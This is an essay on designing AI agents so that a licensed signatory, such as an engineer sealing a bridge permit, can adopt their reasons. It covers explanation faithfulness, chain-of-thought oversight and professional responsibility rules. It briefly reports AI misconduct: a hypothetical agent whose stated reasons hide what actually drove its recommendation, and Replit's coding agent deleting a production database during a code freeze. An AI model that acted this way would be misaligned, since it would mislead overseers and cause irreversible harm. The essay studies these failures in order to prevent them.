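# Designing AI agents whose reasons an accountable human can adopt

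## What it means to sign for an AI agent's work

AI agents are software systems that carry out a task over several steps and propose or take actions. They now prepare engineering designs, diagnoses, program code and official decisions. In much of this work, a law or professional rule still requires a named person to sign before the result takes effect, and that person has to answer for it. The signer did not do the work and may have read only a page about it. Designing an agent for this setting therefore includes working out what the signer has to know and do for the signature to express their own judgment.

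Suppose a haulage company wants to move an electrical transformer by road, on a truck far above the normal legal weight. *Inspection procedures*, part of the online US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires the authorities to analyse such a load for each bridge it crosses and verify that the bridge can safely carry it. A state transport department gives the analysis for one bridge to an AI agent. The agent collects the bridge's plans and inspection reports, runs a structural analysis program and returns a one-page recommendation that the truck may cross. A licensed engineer must sign the page before the department issues the permit.

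Both the agent and the signature in this case are close to existing practice. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent System for Bridge Operation and Maintenance*, built a system that takes instructions in ordinary language, schedules inspection, monitoring and assessment tools, and reasons from their output towards maintenance decisions. A permit analysis is closely related to a load rating, which the eCFR defines as the analysis that determines how much traffic load a bridge can safely carry, using its plans and inspectors' measurements. The Idaho Board of Licensure of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors, in its *Professional Engineering Guidance Document* (2026), advises that inspecting a bridge does not require an engineering licence but load rating one does. In the board's opinion, an unlicensed official may even check the arithmetic in an engineer's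 calculations without practising engineering. The licence covers the application of engineering principles to a particular structure, so the engineer would still have work to do even if the agent's arithmetic were flawless.

The Massachusetts transport department's *Special Permit Vehicle Analysis Guidelines* place these reports under either the state's own bridge section or a professional engineer "in Responsible Charge", a term for the control an engineer must have had over the work. Under the Texas transport department's *Oversize Permits*, reviewers of the heaviest loads must go back to the written inspection record, rather than rely on a database entry, for any bridge on the route with a condition rating of 4 or less.

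### Approval, rubber-stamping and adoption

The engineer in this case is the signatory, the named person who signs for a decision and whom others can hold to account for it. *Follow the Norm*, a 2026 paper on the rationales that AI models give, draws on the political scientist Mark Bovens to define accountability as an actor's obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can ask questions and pass judgment. For the engineer, the forum might be a licensing board or a court. The agent cannot take her place there because it is not a person with moral standing, even if its users readily come to treat it as one.

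The agent gives her a justification, meaning the reasons it presents for its proposal. Suppose those reasons are that the latest inspection found no significant loss of steel in the main girders and that the bridge's calculated capacity exceeds the weight of the truck. When she signs, she gives her approval, which lets the proposal go ahead no matter how much of it she understood.

An engineer who signs a page may have rubber-stamped it, meaning she approved it without judging the reasons. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026), a paper on delegating work to AI agents, defines a rubber stamp more strictly as "approval invariant to content", or approval that would have been given whatever the page said. Few reviewers are that passive. An engineer might have stopped at a missing page or an absurd number, but never asked whether the inspection findings support the conclusion. She doesn't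 meet Lumbroso's definition, but she still hasn't judged the reasons.

Or she may have adopted the reasons, which means she has looked at the inspection findings and the main assumptions of the calculation, decided that they support the crossing, and could defend the decision before the licensing board without the agent's help. She does not have to repeat every step. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, a 2026 paper about managers who act on AI advice, likewise says that asking an executive to reconstruct every operation of a model would be neither feasible nor necessarily informative. But it does require that whoever authorises an action has access to the relevant uncertainty and an effective opportunity to alter, limit or refuse the action. An engineer who can lower the truck's speed or send it by another route has that opportunity, but one who can only click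 "approve" or hold up the whole shipment barely does.

A signature does not show whether the signer considered the reasons for the work, and the file may record who signed without recording the grounds they accepted. The length of the reply does not show this either, since, as Lumbroso points out, a one-word approval can follow real deliberation if the reasoning is on record and the approver has read it. The failure is to approve work whose grounds nobody could retrieve.

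### Normative and motivating reasons

Adoption is about reasons, which can be normative or motivating. A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against a decision, while a motivating reason is a consideration that led the decider to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a Chancellor (finance minister) who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it and may also be her motivating reason. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company, in which case reducing obesity is still a normative reason for the tax but not her motivating reason.

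Motivating reasons can also be false. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of someone who eats spinach for its iron, mistakenly believing it is a good source. They extend the distinction to AI systems by defining "motivating reason" functionally, as information that plays a certain role in determining a system's output, which does not require the system to be aware of anything. On their account, an explanation in terms of reasons must cite information that contributed to the recommendation and exclude confabulations. It need not cite all the information that contributed, just as explanations of human action usually name only the one or two considerations that matter most in the context.

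They prefer motivating reasons to normative ones for this purpose because systems make mistakes. A person who sees what the system relied on can compare it with the facts and may discover a specific malfunction. A list of good reasons put together after the recommendation would hide that malfunction.

In the bridge example, everything on the engineer's page is true. The inspection was clean and the capacity exceeds the load, and both facts count in favour of the crossing. But the agent's files also contain a three-year-old permit for a similar truck on the same bridge. Suppose the agent relied on that permit and would have recommended the crossing whatever the inspectors had found. The clean inspection is then a good reason that did not affect the recommendation. The old permit is a poor basis for it because bridges deteriorate, which is why the eCFR rules call for a new load rating when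 a change in condition warrants it.

If the engineer checks the inspection report and the capacity herself, and together they are enough to justify signing, she loses nothing by this for this one crossing. But those checks don't protect her on anything she leaves to the agent. The page will have led her to believe that the agent takes the condition of the steel into account, and she may rely on that next year, when corrosion has thinned the girders and the agent makes the same recommendation.

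### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers on AI explanations use two terms for this gap. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the answer. The definitions come from a 2020 paper by Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts them and treats faithfulness as a matter of degree. A justification that names only one of two considerations that mattered, for example, is partly faithful.

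*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that an explanation may be fluent, coherent and persuasive and still miss the computations that influenced the output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes another possibility, a text that tracks a model's internal states closely but in a private code that no human can read. A signatory could not use such a text, even though it would be faithful.

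*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gives the engineer the most practical way to understand faithfulness. Reading a faithful explanation should make someone better at predicting what the model would answer if the case were slightly different. From her page, the engineer would predict that badly corroded girders would have led to a refusal. In the case with the old permit, that prediction is wrong, and she couldn't discover the error by rereading the page. Someone would have to change the inspection findings, run the agent again and see whether the recommendation changed, which is roughly how researchers measure faithfulness.

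Neither term refers to whether the reasons are correct, since a perfectly faithful account can describe a bad calculation. Luo and colleagues raise a related worry that, in bridge work, a language model's chain of reasoning can be coherent as text but lack any explicable correspondence to the mechanics of the structure. An engineer has to check for that defect separately, by comparing the reasoning with the bridge.

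### Four layers between the computation and the reader

Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that learns from a large amount of text and produces its output a fragment at a time. The model often writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and this text is called its chain of thought. The chain of thought is separate from the justification, which the model writes for somebody to read.

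*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma et al., 2026) distinguishes four layers that an observer might have access to, ordered by their distance from the model's computation.

| Layer | What it consists of | What can go wrong on the way to it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal computation | Numerical activity inside the model and the causal pathways through it | (starting point) |
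| Raw reasoning | The chain of thought as the model generated it | It can omit or misrepresent factors that drove the answer |
| Summarised reasoning | A shortened or filtered version, such as a provider's "thinking summary" | It can drop hedges, backtracking and self-corrections, and add unsupported claims or more coherence than the original had |
| Final explanation | The text in the interface or report | It can favour clarity, company policy or persuasion over fidelity to the reasoning |

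Signatories usually see only the final explanation, so they can miss problems that appear in the raw reasoning. Suppose the bridge agent's raw reasoning contains two calculations. In the first, which allows for ordinary traffic in the next lane, the bridge's capacity falls slightly short. In the second, the truck is alone on the bridge and the capacity is sufficient. The reasoning also includes a note that nothing in the file confirms that anyone will close the other lane. The second calculation is not improper, and TxDOT describes single-lane load distributions as usual for its heaviest loads. But the result holds only if somebody keeps other vehicles off the bridge.

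The summary reads, "Analysed a single-vehicle crossing and found adequate capacity." It omits the failed first attempt and the doubt about the lane. The final explanation reads, "Calculated capacity exceeds the load." Nothing in that sentence would prompt an engineer to make a lane closure a condition of the permit. Each cut was reasonable editing, and nobody lied to her. The old permit's influence may never have appeared in the raw reasoning, in which case even the complete chain of thought would not have helped.

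Li and colleagues worked directly with only internal activity and raw reasoning. They argue that summaries and final explanations can lose information, but they leave the study of those losses to future work. They also caution against treating access as a solution. A chain of thought can be visible without being accurate, complete or useful, and the innermost layer consists of numbers that a bridge engineer could not read.

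A signatory therefore doesn't always need more text. In a programming example from Lumbroso, an agent reconciles two clashing versions of the same code and reports that it kept the newer one. That sentence may be a true account or a gloss that heads off further questions, and the reviewer can't tell which from the wording. Alongside the sentence, the reviewer can use the record of the changed lines and a specific reason that can be checked, such as that the older version still referred to a component that no longer exists. The bridge engineer's equivalent would be the lane assumption, stated next to the result with a pointer to the calculation that depends on it.

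### The design problem

For the engineer to make the agent's reasons her own, four conditions have to hold. The reasons must be true, which depends on the steel and the weight of the truck. They must be operative, meaning that they actually produced the recommendation. She must be able to check them with the documents, time and competence she has. And she must actually judge them before she signs, which no property of the agent or its text can guarantee. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold. For example, a true and operative reason on page thirty may never be judged, and a reason she weighs carefully may have played no part in the recommendation. The conditions can also conflict, since a developer who shortens a justification to make it easier to check may cut the assumption about the empty lane. When an organisation cannot give the signatory the access she needs, *Executive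 Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* suggests that reducing the scope or irreversibility of the commitment may be more defensible than adding documentation. For the transformer, reducing the commitment could mean choosing a route that avoids the bridge.

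## Deciding whether the signatory needs the agent's reasons

Giving a signatory reasons that are true, operative and checkable takes work, and judging them takes her time, so a designer should first establish whether the decision calls for such reasons. One option is to have a person adopt the agent's reasons case by case. Another is to certify the agent for a particular task and let people rely on its record, as a doctor relies on a drug's trial results. An organisation can also drop the individual signature and accept liability for its agent's actions, so that anyone the agent harms has a claim against the organisation.

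### The argument from responsibility

Baum and colleagues argue for giving the signatory reasons. In their example, Herbert, a human resources manager, is filling a management position with the help of a system that ranks applicants. April, a Black woman who applied, could rightly blame Herbert if he rejected her because of her race and gender. But if a fully automated system rejected her on the same grounds, there might be nobody to blame, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

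Baum and colleagues want to close the gap partly because people who face blame have a motive to take care. April also seems entitled to an apology or amends from somebody, unlike the victim of a natural disaster, because people built and used the system that wronged her. The obvious candidates are the developers or the managers who bought the system, but they may have had no way to foresee the error. A well-tested system can still fail on an unusual combination of features, and developers often lack the data on protected characteristics, such as sexual orientation, they need to test for bias. The system may even be the least biased one anyone could have built. They therefore conclude that in many cases a person should make the decision, with the system only giving a recommendation.

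A person is responsible for an action only if she is in a position to know what she is doing, under the description that matters. Philosophers call this the epistemic condition on responsibility, and it means that having a person there is not enough. If someone flips a light switch and a fault nobody could have foreseen electrocutes a neighbour, she is responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. Suppose that a trusted body has accredited Herbert's system, but it is biased against Black women, and Herbert follows its advice without knowing its reasons. He knows that he is rejecting April, but he is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her. If he had seen that the system gave weight to her postcode, he might have recognised a mostly Black neighbourhood and checked how similar candidates from elsewhere had fared.

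In a second version of the story, Herbert reads the top ten applications himself and places April in his top three. She has more relevant experience than most, has excellent grades from Yale, speaks a foreign language and has worked abroad. These are good but not conclusive reasons to choose her. The system leaves her out of its top three without explanation. It may be biased, or it may have detected that applicants with exactly these strengths soon leave for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which, so his choice is arbitrary whether he keeps April or drops her, and he wouldn't know how to hire badly even if he wanted to damage the company.

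Baum and colleagues derive a dilemma from this. If Herbert and the system agree, or if his own reasons are conclusive, the recommendation is pointless. If they disagree and his reasons are not conclusive, the recommendation could improve his decision, but without an explanation he cannot know what he is doing. He then cannot bear the responsibility he was kept in the process to bear.

The system's reasons would let Herbert find the source of the disagreement. He and the system may be relying on different information, for instance about how much experience April has, or treating the same information differently. Suppose both have the information that April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. The system gives the degree no weight and counts the bribe against April as a sign of poor integrity. Herbert, who has few scruples, also discounts the degree but sees a rich and well-connected family as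 an asset. It would not help him much to learn only that the system would have recommended April if there had been no bribe, because he still couldn't tell whether the bribe just cancelled the value of the degree, which he agrees with, or also counted against her, which he doesn't.

The first half of the dilemma is too strong. A second assessment that agrees with Herbert's own gives him grounds for more confidence, provided he reached his view independently. The second half also depends on that independence. Herbert can disagree with the system only because he has read the applications, whereas someone who signs an agent's report may not have formed her own view beforehand. She is more like Herbert in the case where he followed an accredited system and missed its bias. The case for giving her the agent's reasons depends on whether she would notice a hidden error if she saw those reasons,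 which is an empirical question.

### Answering for a decision

Baum and colleagues use "responsibility" to mean being a fitting target of blame. A signatory also has to answer for her decision, even when nothing has gone wrong. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener adopts a definition on which a person is answerable if others can intelligibly ask for her justifying reasons. She has to say what good she saw in acting as she did, not just explain what caused the outcome, as an eyewitness to an accident could.

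Herbert could tell April why he relied on the system, perhaps because an independent body had accredited it, or he could tell her why it was right to reject her. To give the second answer, he needs reasons that apply to her application. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, argues similarly that when nobody understands a system, the human intermediary can no longer justify its results and can at best explain the intentions behind using it.

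Kiener doesn't think AI creates a responsibility gap. He starts from the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. The driver still owes the family an answer, even if he can say only that he took every care and could not have prevented it. On Kiener's account, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. He applies this to a self-driving car whose software speeds up when fog seems to clear and whose owner has fitted fuel-saving tyres with less grip. The car crashes only because these two things combine. The software's designer and the owner are both answerable, and in a realistic case testers, regulators and many others would be too.

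The difficulty is then that too many people could be held answerable, and singling one out would be arbitrary. Kiener suggests that someone can take responsibility by declaring it, which permits others to hold that person answerable without injustice. A professional signature could be such a declaration. If so, the signature can determine who must answer even when the signatory has understood nothing, and the agent's reasons affect only how good an answer she can give.

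### Relying on a track record

People often rely on things they cannot explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Relying on a plausible explanation has sometimes done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong. By this argument, a hospital that turns down the more accurate of two diagnostic systems because nobody can explain it accepts avoidable illness and death. It would do better to test each system on the exact task, compare it with doctors, and discourage untested uses.

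People who demand explanations often cite a case that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015, in which models for predicting death from pneumonia had learned to rate patients with asthma as low-risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care, and fewer of them died as a result. The rating was accurate as a prediction of who would die under normal care, but it might have killed people if it had been used to decide who could safely go home. A defender of track records would correctly say that nobody had validated the model for that second use. But anyone who could read the rule about asthma would see the danger at once, without a trial in which asthma patients went home.

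Baum and colleagues concede that a track record can sometimes settle a disagreement, but they argue that in many situations the person and the system have equally good or bad records, and that for some tasks a record is hard to establish. Herbert's task is one of these, because his company never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed. The bridge permit is an intermediate case. An uneventful crossing is weak evidence of a good analysis, because bridges have safety margins and most trucks would get across even after a poor one. But the transport department could compare the agent's results with full analyses by independent engineers.

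A system with a good average record can still make bad decisions. The Lamarr Institute's *That wasn't me!*, a plain-language version of the argument by Eva Schmidt, describes a hypothetical hiring system that a trusted organisation has certified as free of bias. The system is still biased in rare situations, such as when applicants have a certain combination of race and gender. An AI agent, unlike a drug, can also change after it has been tested. Its developer can replace the model inside it at any time, and the old record may not apply to the new version.

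### Reasons taken on trust

When the signatory relies on a good record, whether she can call the agent's reasons her own depends partly on their subject. Few people object to taking a laboratory's word for the strength of a steel sample. Taking somebody's word for what is morally right, which philosophers call moral deference, is more controversial.

The philosopher Alison Hills considers a woman who believes that eating meat is wrong because a reliable friend has told her so. Hills argues that the woman may know it is wrong but does not understand why. If she understood why, she could explain the judgment in her own words, derive it from the reasons for it, and reach the right judgment in a similar case. Adoption requires much the same abilities, so a signatory who merely trusts the agent has not adopted its reasons, even if her trust is justified.

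David Enoch defends moral deference with the example of a man who tends to support his country's wars when they begin and regret it later, and who has a friend with better judgment about them. If the man ignores his friend so that he can work out the answer himself, he puts other people at greater risk of injustice for the sake of his own moral achievement. In hiring, the same reasoning suggests that April is better off with a manager who defers to a fairer adviser than with one who fully understands his own unfair decision.

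Enoch gives a good reason to approve on trust in some cases, but a signatory who relied on a certified agent should record that she did so, rather than sign its reasons as though she had weighed them. Enoch's argument also requires evidence that the adviser is the better moral judge. Hindsight provides some in the example of the wars, but it is hard to imagine a comparable test of whether a mother's bribe should count against her daughter. An accuracy figure for the hiring system would not be such a test.

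### When the signatory only absorbs the blame

Baum and colleagues see an advantage in having a human in the loop, who is easy to identify as a candidate for responsibility. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, warns that the human operator nearest to a failure in a highly automated system may take the blame for it, even if she had little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

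Both works discuss the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Baum and colleagues consider the driver the most salient candidate for responsibility, though not the only one. Elish looks at the rest of the system. The car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's self-driving mode had disabled the manufacturer's safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time. The driver may have been streaming a television programme, so she was hardly blameless. But Uber had given her the job of watching a machine and suddenly taking over from it, which people were already well known to be bad at.

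Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board, shows how a design can lead its operators to fail. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. At the steepest angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. American headlines still focused on the pilots. According to Elish, the autopilot had worked correctly under its certification, which required it to give the pilots a specified time to take over but did not cover how pilots and automation interact. She suggests rethinking certification to include that interaction, but leaves open how to certify systems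 without clear boundaries, such as those based on deep learning.

Operators don't always become crumple zones. When software errors in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, blame fell on the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain, and that months of inquiry had preceded the publicity. Giving a signatory reasons can therefore expose her to blame, because without them she can say that she couldn't have known, but after receiving a long report she will be told that the warning was in it. Reasons protect her only if she can use them. According to Buddeberg, this requires that she understand the system's proposals and how it works, be able to consider the moral and legal aspects of each decision, and have enough time for a critical review.

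In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) doubts that people can do this job even under good conditions. He surveyed 41 policy documents that call for human oversight and compared them with research on how people use algorithmic advice. Police in London judged the matches of a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the actual rate. When judges in several American jurisdictions overrode their algorithms, they often did so to detain defendants whom the algorithm would have released. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. In the studies he cites, explanations did not improve people's use of predictions and sometimes increased their trust in wrong ones.

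The finding on explanations is a serious problem for Baum and colleagues' argument, which depends on Herbert spotting the system's mistakes once he has its reasons. It isn't decisive, because Green's evidence predates today's agents and much of it concerns risk scores and other predictions that gave people little to check. A justification that refers the reader to an inspection report or a calculation may work better, but given Green's survey, a designer can't assume that it will.

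Green also argues that a promise of human oversight makes it easier to adopt systems that nobody should use. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use the score if it may not change any sentence. Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match, and the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation". The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the officers, because they chose to use the technology.

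Green's alternative is to oversee the institution's decision to adopt an algorithm. An agency would have to explain in writing why it should use the algorithm in its decisions. If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency would also have to show through experiments, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, that they can. The public or a democratically accountable body would then review the agency's report, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. He does not want to remove people from decisions, but he would have agencies do without an algorithm if they cannot show that human oversight of it works.

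### Holding the organisation liable

An organisation that cannot give a signatory real control could stop asking for her signature and itself take responsibility for the agent. It may be held responsible anyway. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an Air Canada chatbot that wrongly told a passenger he could claim a discount after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal rejected the argument.

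Baum and colleagues allow that the law may impose strict liability, under which the liable party must pay even if nobody was at fault. They also accept full automation in a limited number of cases. One is film recommendation, where the stakes are very low. Another is a self-driving car that is clearly safer than human drivers and would have no time to explain a situation and hand over control.

Liability weakens their argument from incentives. They worry that if only a system's developer were responsible, the many companies using it could be careless. But a company that has to pay for its own agent's mistakes has a motive to prevent them, whether or not it can blame an employee. Liability does less for April, who might receive compensation without anyone having to explain why the company rejected her or admit that it was wrong. That would hardly matter to the Air Canada passenger, who wanted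 his money back.

### Criteria for choosing

Certification depends on whether somebody can score the outcomes. The results have to become known, preferably soon, and be measurable without relying on the agent's own account. Herbert's shortlist doesn't meet these conditions, but reading medical scans often does, because a later biopsy can confirm or refute the diagnosis.

Decisions that involve value judgments are less suited to certification, even where the facts are easy to score. Green advises agencies to consider both how much discretion a decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If it needs little and the algorithm is trustworthy, the agency can rely mostly on the algorithm. In mixed cases, Green would leave the decision to people by default and bring in the algorithm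 only where research shows that it improves their decisions.

It also matters whether the decision affects someone who is owed reasons. A useful test is whether it singles out a person who could reasonably ask "Why me?", such as a rejected applicant or someone who has lost a state benefit. Telling them that the system is right 97% of the time would not answer that question. In some of these cases, the law also sets its own tests of whether a human was really involved. Buddeberg thinks that people may have to justify themselves to everyone their actions affect, directly or indirectly, but this is too broad to help a designer choose, because almost every decision affects somebody.

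If errors are reversible, an organisation can often let the agent act, screen its actions automatically, hear complaints and pay for what goes wrong. For example, it can refund a customer who was misquoted a fare. These remedies may not be enough when an agent destroys something, as Replit's coding agent did when it deleted a company's production database during a code freeze. Li, Liu and colleagues cite this case to argue that checks belong before irreversible actions. The check need not always be a person's judgment, since doctors give certified drugs even though they cannot take back a dose. But irreversible errors call for stronger evidence about the agent's record or the signatory's ability to catch mistakes.

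When these criteria conflict within a single decision, the designer can sometimes divide it. A hospital might certify a system for reading scans and still expect the doctor to discuss reasons with the patient before they choose surgery. Herbert's decision is harder to divide. Nobody can score it well, it involves values, and April is owed an explanation, all of which favour giving Herbert reasons he can adopt. If trials show that managers miss the system's mistakes even when they have its reasons, the company should stop using the ranking.

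A licensed engineer has to sign the transformer permit, so the designer can decide only which parts of the work the engineer may take on trust. She can rely on a well-tested structural program for the arithmetic. But she can't tell from the agent's record on other bridges whether the last inspection of this bridge is still accurate, or whether anyone will close the other lane for this crossing.

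## What engineers must do before sealing someone else's design

Engineers have long signed work that other people prepared, and licensing boards have rules about how much of it the signing engineer must have controlled, checked or redone. Most of these rules are older than AI agents, but to write them, the boards had to decide what makes another person's reasoning an engineer's own.

### What a seal asserts

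A licensed engineer in the United States marks a final drawing, calculation or report with her seal, her signature and the date. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) writes *Model Rules* as a template for state licensing boards. Under the 2022 version, the seal certifies that she did the work herself or had responsible charge of it, which NCEES's model law defines as direct control and personal supervision of engineering work. By sealing the work, she therefore vouches for how it was produced as well as for its quality. An engineer who seals a bridge analysis that she neither did nor supervised makes a false certification, even if the analysis is faultless.

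The *Model Rules* set four conditions for responsible charge, and the engineer must document that she met all four. The client must bring the request to her or her firm. She must supervise the documents' preparation and contribute to them before they are complete. She must review the final version. She must have the authority to make any necessary changes, and she must make them.

An engineer who works with an AI agent can easily meet three of these conditions. Supervising the preparation is harder, because an agent that finishes in four minutes leaves her no work in progress to look at. A developer could let her supervise by making the agent stop at the points where an engineer would want a say. For example, the bridge agent could choose an inspection report and a traffic assumption, then wait for her to confirm or change them before it calculates anything.

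*Responsible Charge*, a position statement by the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), is stricter. The society expects the engineer to be active in the work "from conception to completion" and rules out reviewing documents after they are prepared without having been involved in the design. The Nebraska Board of Engineers and Architects (2025) also expects involvement from conceptual design through construction. It wrote its rule to prevent "plan stamping", in which an engineer only adds a seal at the end.

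Eben writes in *Rules regulating how Professional Engineers exercise "Responsible charge" have changed* that until May 2024, North Carolina engineers could exercise responsible charge only over employees. An AI agent would almost certainly not have qualified as an employee. The state has since dropped that restriction, so the engineer's knowledge and control now matter more than employment.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

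Early involvement does not guarantee that anybody checks the critical detail. On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, collapsed during a dance and killed 114 people. The structural engineers had drawn the walkways one above the other, hanging from long steel rods that ran from the ceiling through the upper walkway to the lower one. The steel fabricator proposed using two sets of shorter rods instead, one from the ceiling to the upper walkway and one from the upper walkway to the lower. This change roughly doubled the load on the connections at the upper walkway, because they now had to hold up both walkways instead of only the upper one.

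Jack Gillum, the engineer of record, had sealed the structural drawings, and his firm returned the fabricator's revised drawings with its review stamp. Nobody had calculated whether the connections were strong enough. The engineers said fabricators customarily designed such connections, while the fabricator had thought the engineers' drawing was a finished design. Investigators from the National Bureau of Standards found that even the original connection would have had only about 60% of the strength the city's building code required. Missouri's licensing board revoked the licences of Gillum and his project engineer, Daniel Duncan.

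A short calculation would have exposed the error, but a rule about when the engineer joins the project would not have, because Gillum's firm had been responsible for the structure since the design stage. An agent could easily make a change like the fabricator's, replacing one detail with another that is simpler to build and listing it among forty routine edits.

### Adopting a finished design

Sometimes an engineer cannot have been involved in a design from the start, because the original engineer has died or a client wants to reuse old plans. The Florida Administrative Code's *Procedures for a Successor Professional Engineer Adopting As Their Own the Work* covers such cases. A successor engineer may reuse sealed plans or calculations under her own seal without redrawing them, but she must keep complete documentation of having "rethought and reworked the entire design process". She must also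 be able to produce her calculations, research and records of site visits on demand. Before she seals anything, she must notify the original engineer by certified letter or other verifiable means. She also replaces the original engineer's title block, seal and signature with her own.

Reworking a design is more demanding than checking it. An engineer could check every statement on the agent's page about the transformer, find them all true, and still miss the assumption that no other vehicle will be on the bridge, because the page doesn't state it. If she reworked the analysis, starting with the bridge and the truck, she would have to decide what other traffic to allow for before she could calculate anything, so she would find the open lane whether or not the agent had mentioned it.

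Florida makes an exception for supporting work. An engineer who relies on a soil investigation, geotechnical report or legal survey while providing her own original service is not adopting that work, so she doesn't have to redo it. The exception applies only if she uses it to support her own work and doesn't present it as her own product. A foundation designer can therefore take the soil's strength from a geotechnical engineer's report, but the exception doesn't cover taking the foundation design itself from another engineer.

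For the transformer permit, the bridge inspection report resembles a supporting report, while the agent's recommendation is what the engineer is sealing. The agent's structural analysis is harder to classify. If a specialist engineer had sealed it, the engineer sealing the recommendation could perhaps rely on it as a supporting report. But no other professional answers for an analysis that comes from the agent alone, so treating it as a supporting report would leave no engineer responsible for the central calculation.

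NCEES's template has a successor provision too. The same section that requires supervision during preparation lets an engineer take charge afterwards in three situations: the original engineer is unavailable, someone is adapting a standard design to a particular site, or an engineer licensed elsewhere has sealed the plans. The successor must perform all the professional services, including building a complete design file with design criteria, calculations and research into applicable codes. As in Florida, she need not repeat the drafting if the drawings accurately reflect her own work. NCEES also puts the burden of proof on her. Florida also requires her to notify the original engineer, who may know of a problem that the plans do not show.

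Neither provision mentions AI, and Florida's applies to plans that an engineer has already sealed. In *Regulation in the AI Era* (2025), Raybon, the executive director of Florida's engineering board, asks whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" something an algorithm produced. She answers that only a licensed engineer in responsible charge can take responsibility for it, which leaves open what a sufficient review would involve. The successor rules suggest that the engineer should rethink the design. If she has to do that for a design another licensed engineer has already sealed, it is hard to see why an agent's design should need less. An engineer reviewing an agent's design does have one advantage over a successor, because she can set the agent's task and have it rerun the analysis on different assumptions.

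### Ethics case 24-2

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review applied the idea of responsible charge to AI in Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, which NSPE (2025) announced that September. Engineer A, an environmental engineer, has strong technical skills but is less confident as a writer. Engineer B, the mentor who used to review A's drafts, has retired. A client wants a report on a newly recognised contaminant, with an analysis of groundwater data from a site that A has monitored for more than a year. The client also wants plans and specifications for changes to the site's groundwater infrastructure. A uses AI software for both jobs, including a drafting tool that is new to the market and that A had never used before.

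For the report, A enters the client's information, refines the prompts a few times and gets a first draft. A then checks its key facts against journal articles, searches for copied wording and edits some of the text. A labels the report a draft but seals it. The client is mostly satisfied but finds that it reads as if two people wrote it, with an exceptionally polished introduction and a groundwater section that needs minor edits.

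A gives the AI-generated plans only a cursory review and adjusts some elements to suit the site. This time the client finds misaligned dimensions and missing safety features that local regulations require.

The board concluded that A's use of AI for the report was partly ethical. A was competent in the subject and had checked the text much as A would have checked an intern's draft, so the report remained under A's direction and control. But A had uploaded the client's private information without permission and had not documented the necessary technical citations. The board treated uploading the information to an "open-source" interface as making it public. Whether the information becomes public depends on where the software runs, since an open-source program on A's own computer need not send the data to anyone.

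The board did not object to the tool used to draft the plans, but it found that Engineer A acted unethically by sealing them without maintaining responsible charge over the tool and its output. It held that AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as human work, and it compared directing an AI program to directing an intern. The engineer should set guidelines and constraints, challenge the recommendations, and accept the result only once she understands it and it meets her own standards and the profession's.

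The board quoted NSPE's position that reviewing documents after they are prepared is not responsible charge. Yet A did much the same before the review in both jobs, supplying the information and letting the software produce a draft. The jobs differed mainly in how well A checked that draft. The board in effect accepted a careful review after the fact, at least for a report on a subject A knew well.

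A cursory review is also riskier for plans than for a report of this kind. The report's introduction described how people make and use the contaminant, and A could look up those facts one at a time. Checking each item on a plan separately doesn't show whether the parts fit together or whether a safety feature is missing. To notice a missing feature, an engineer must already know what the design needs.

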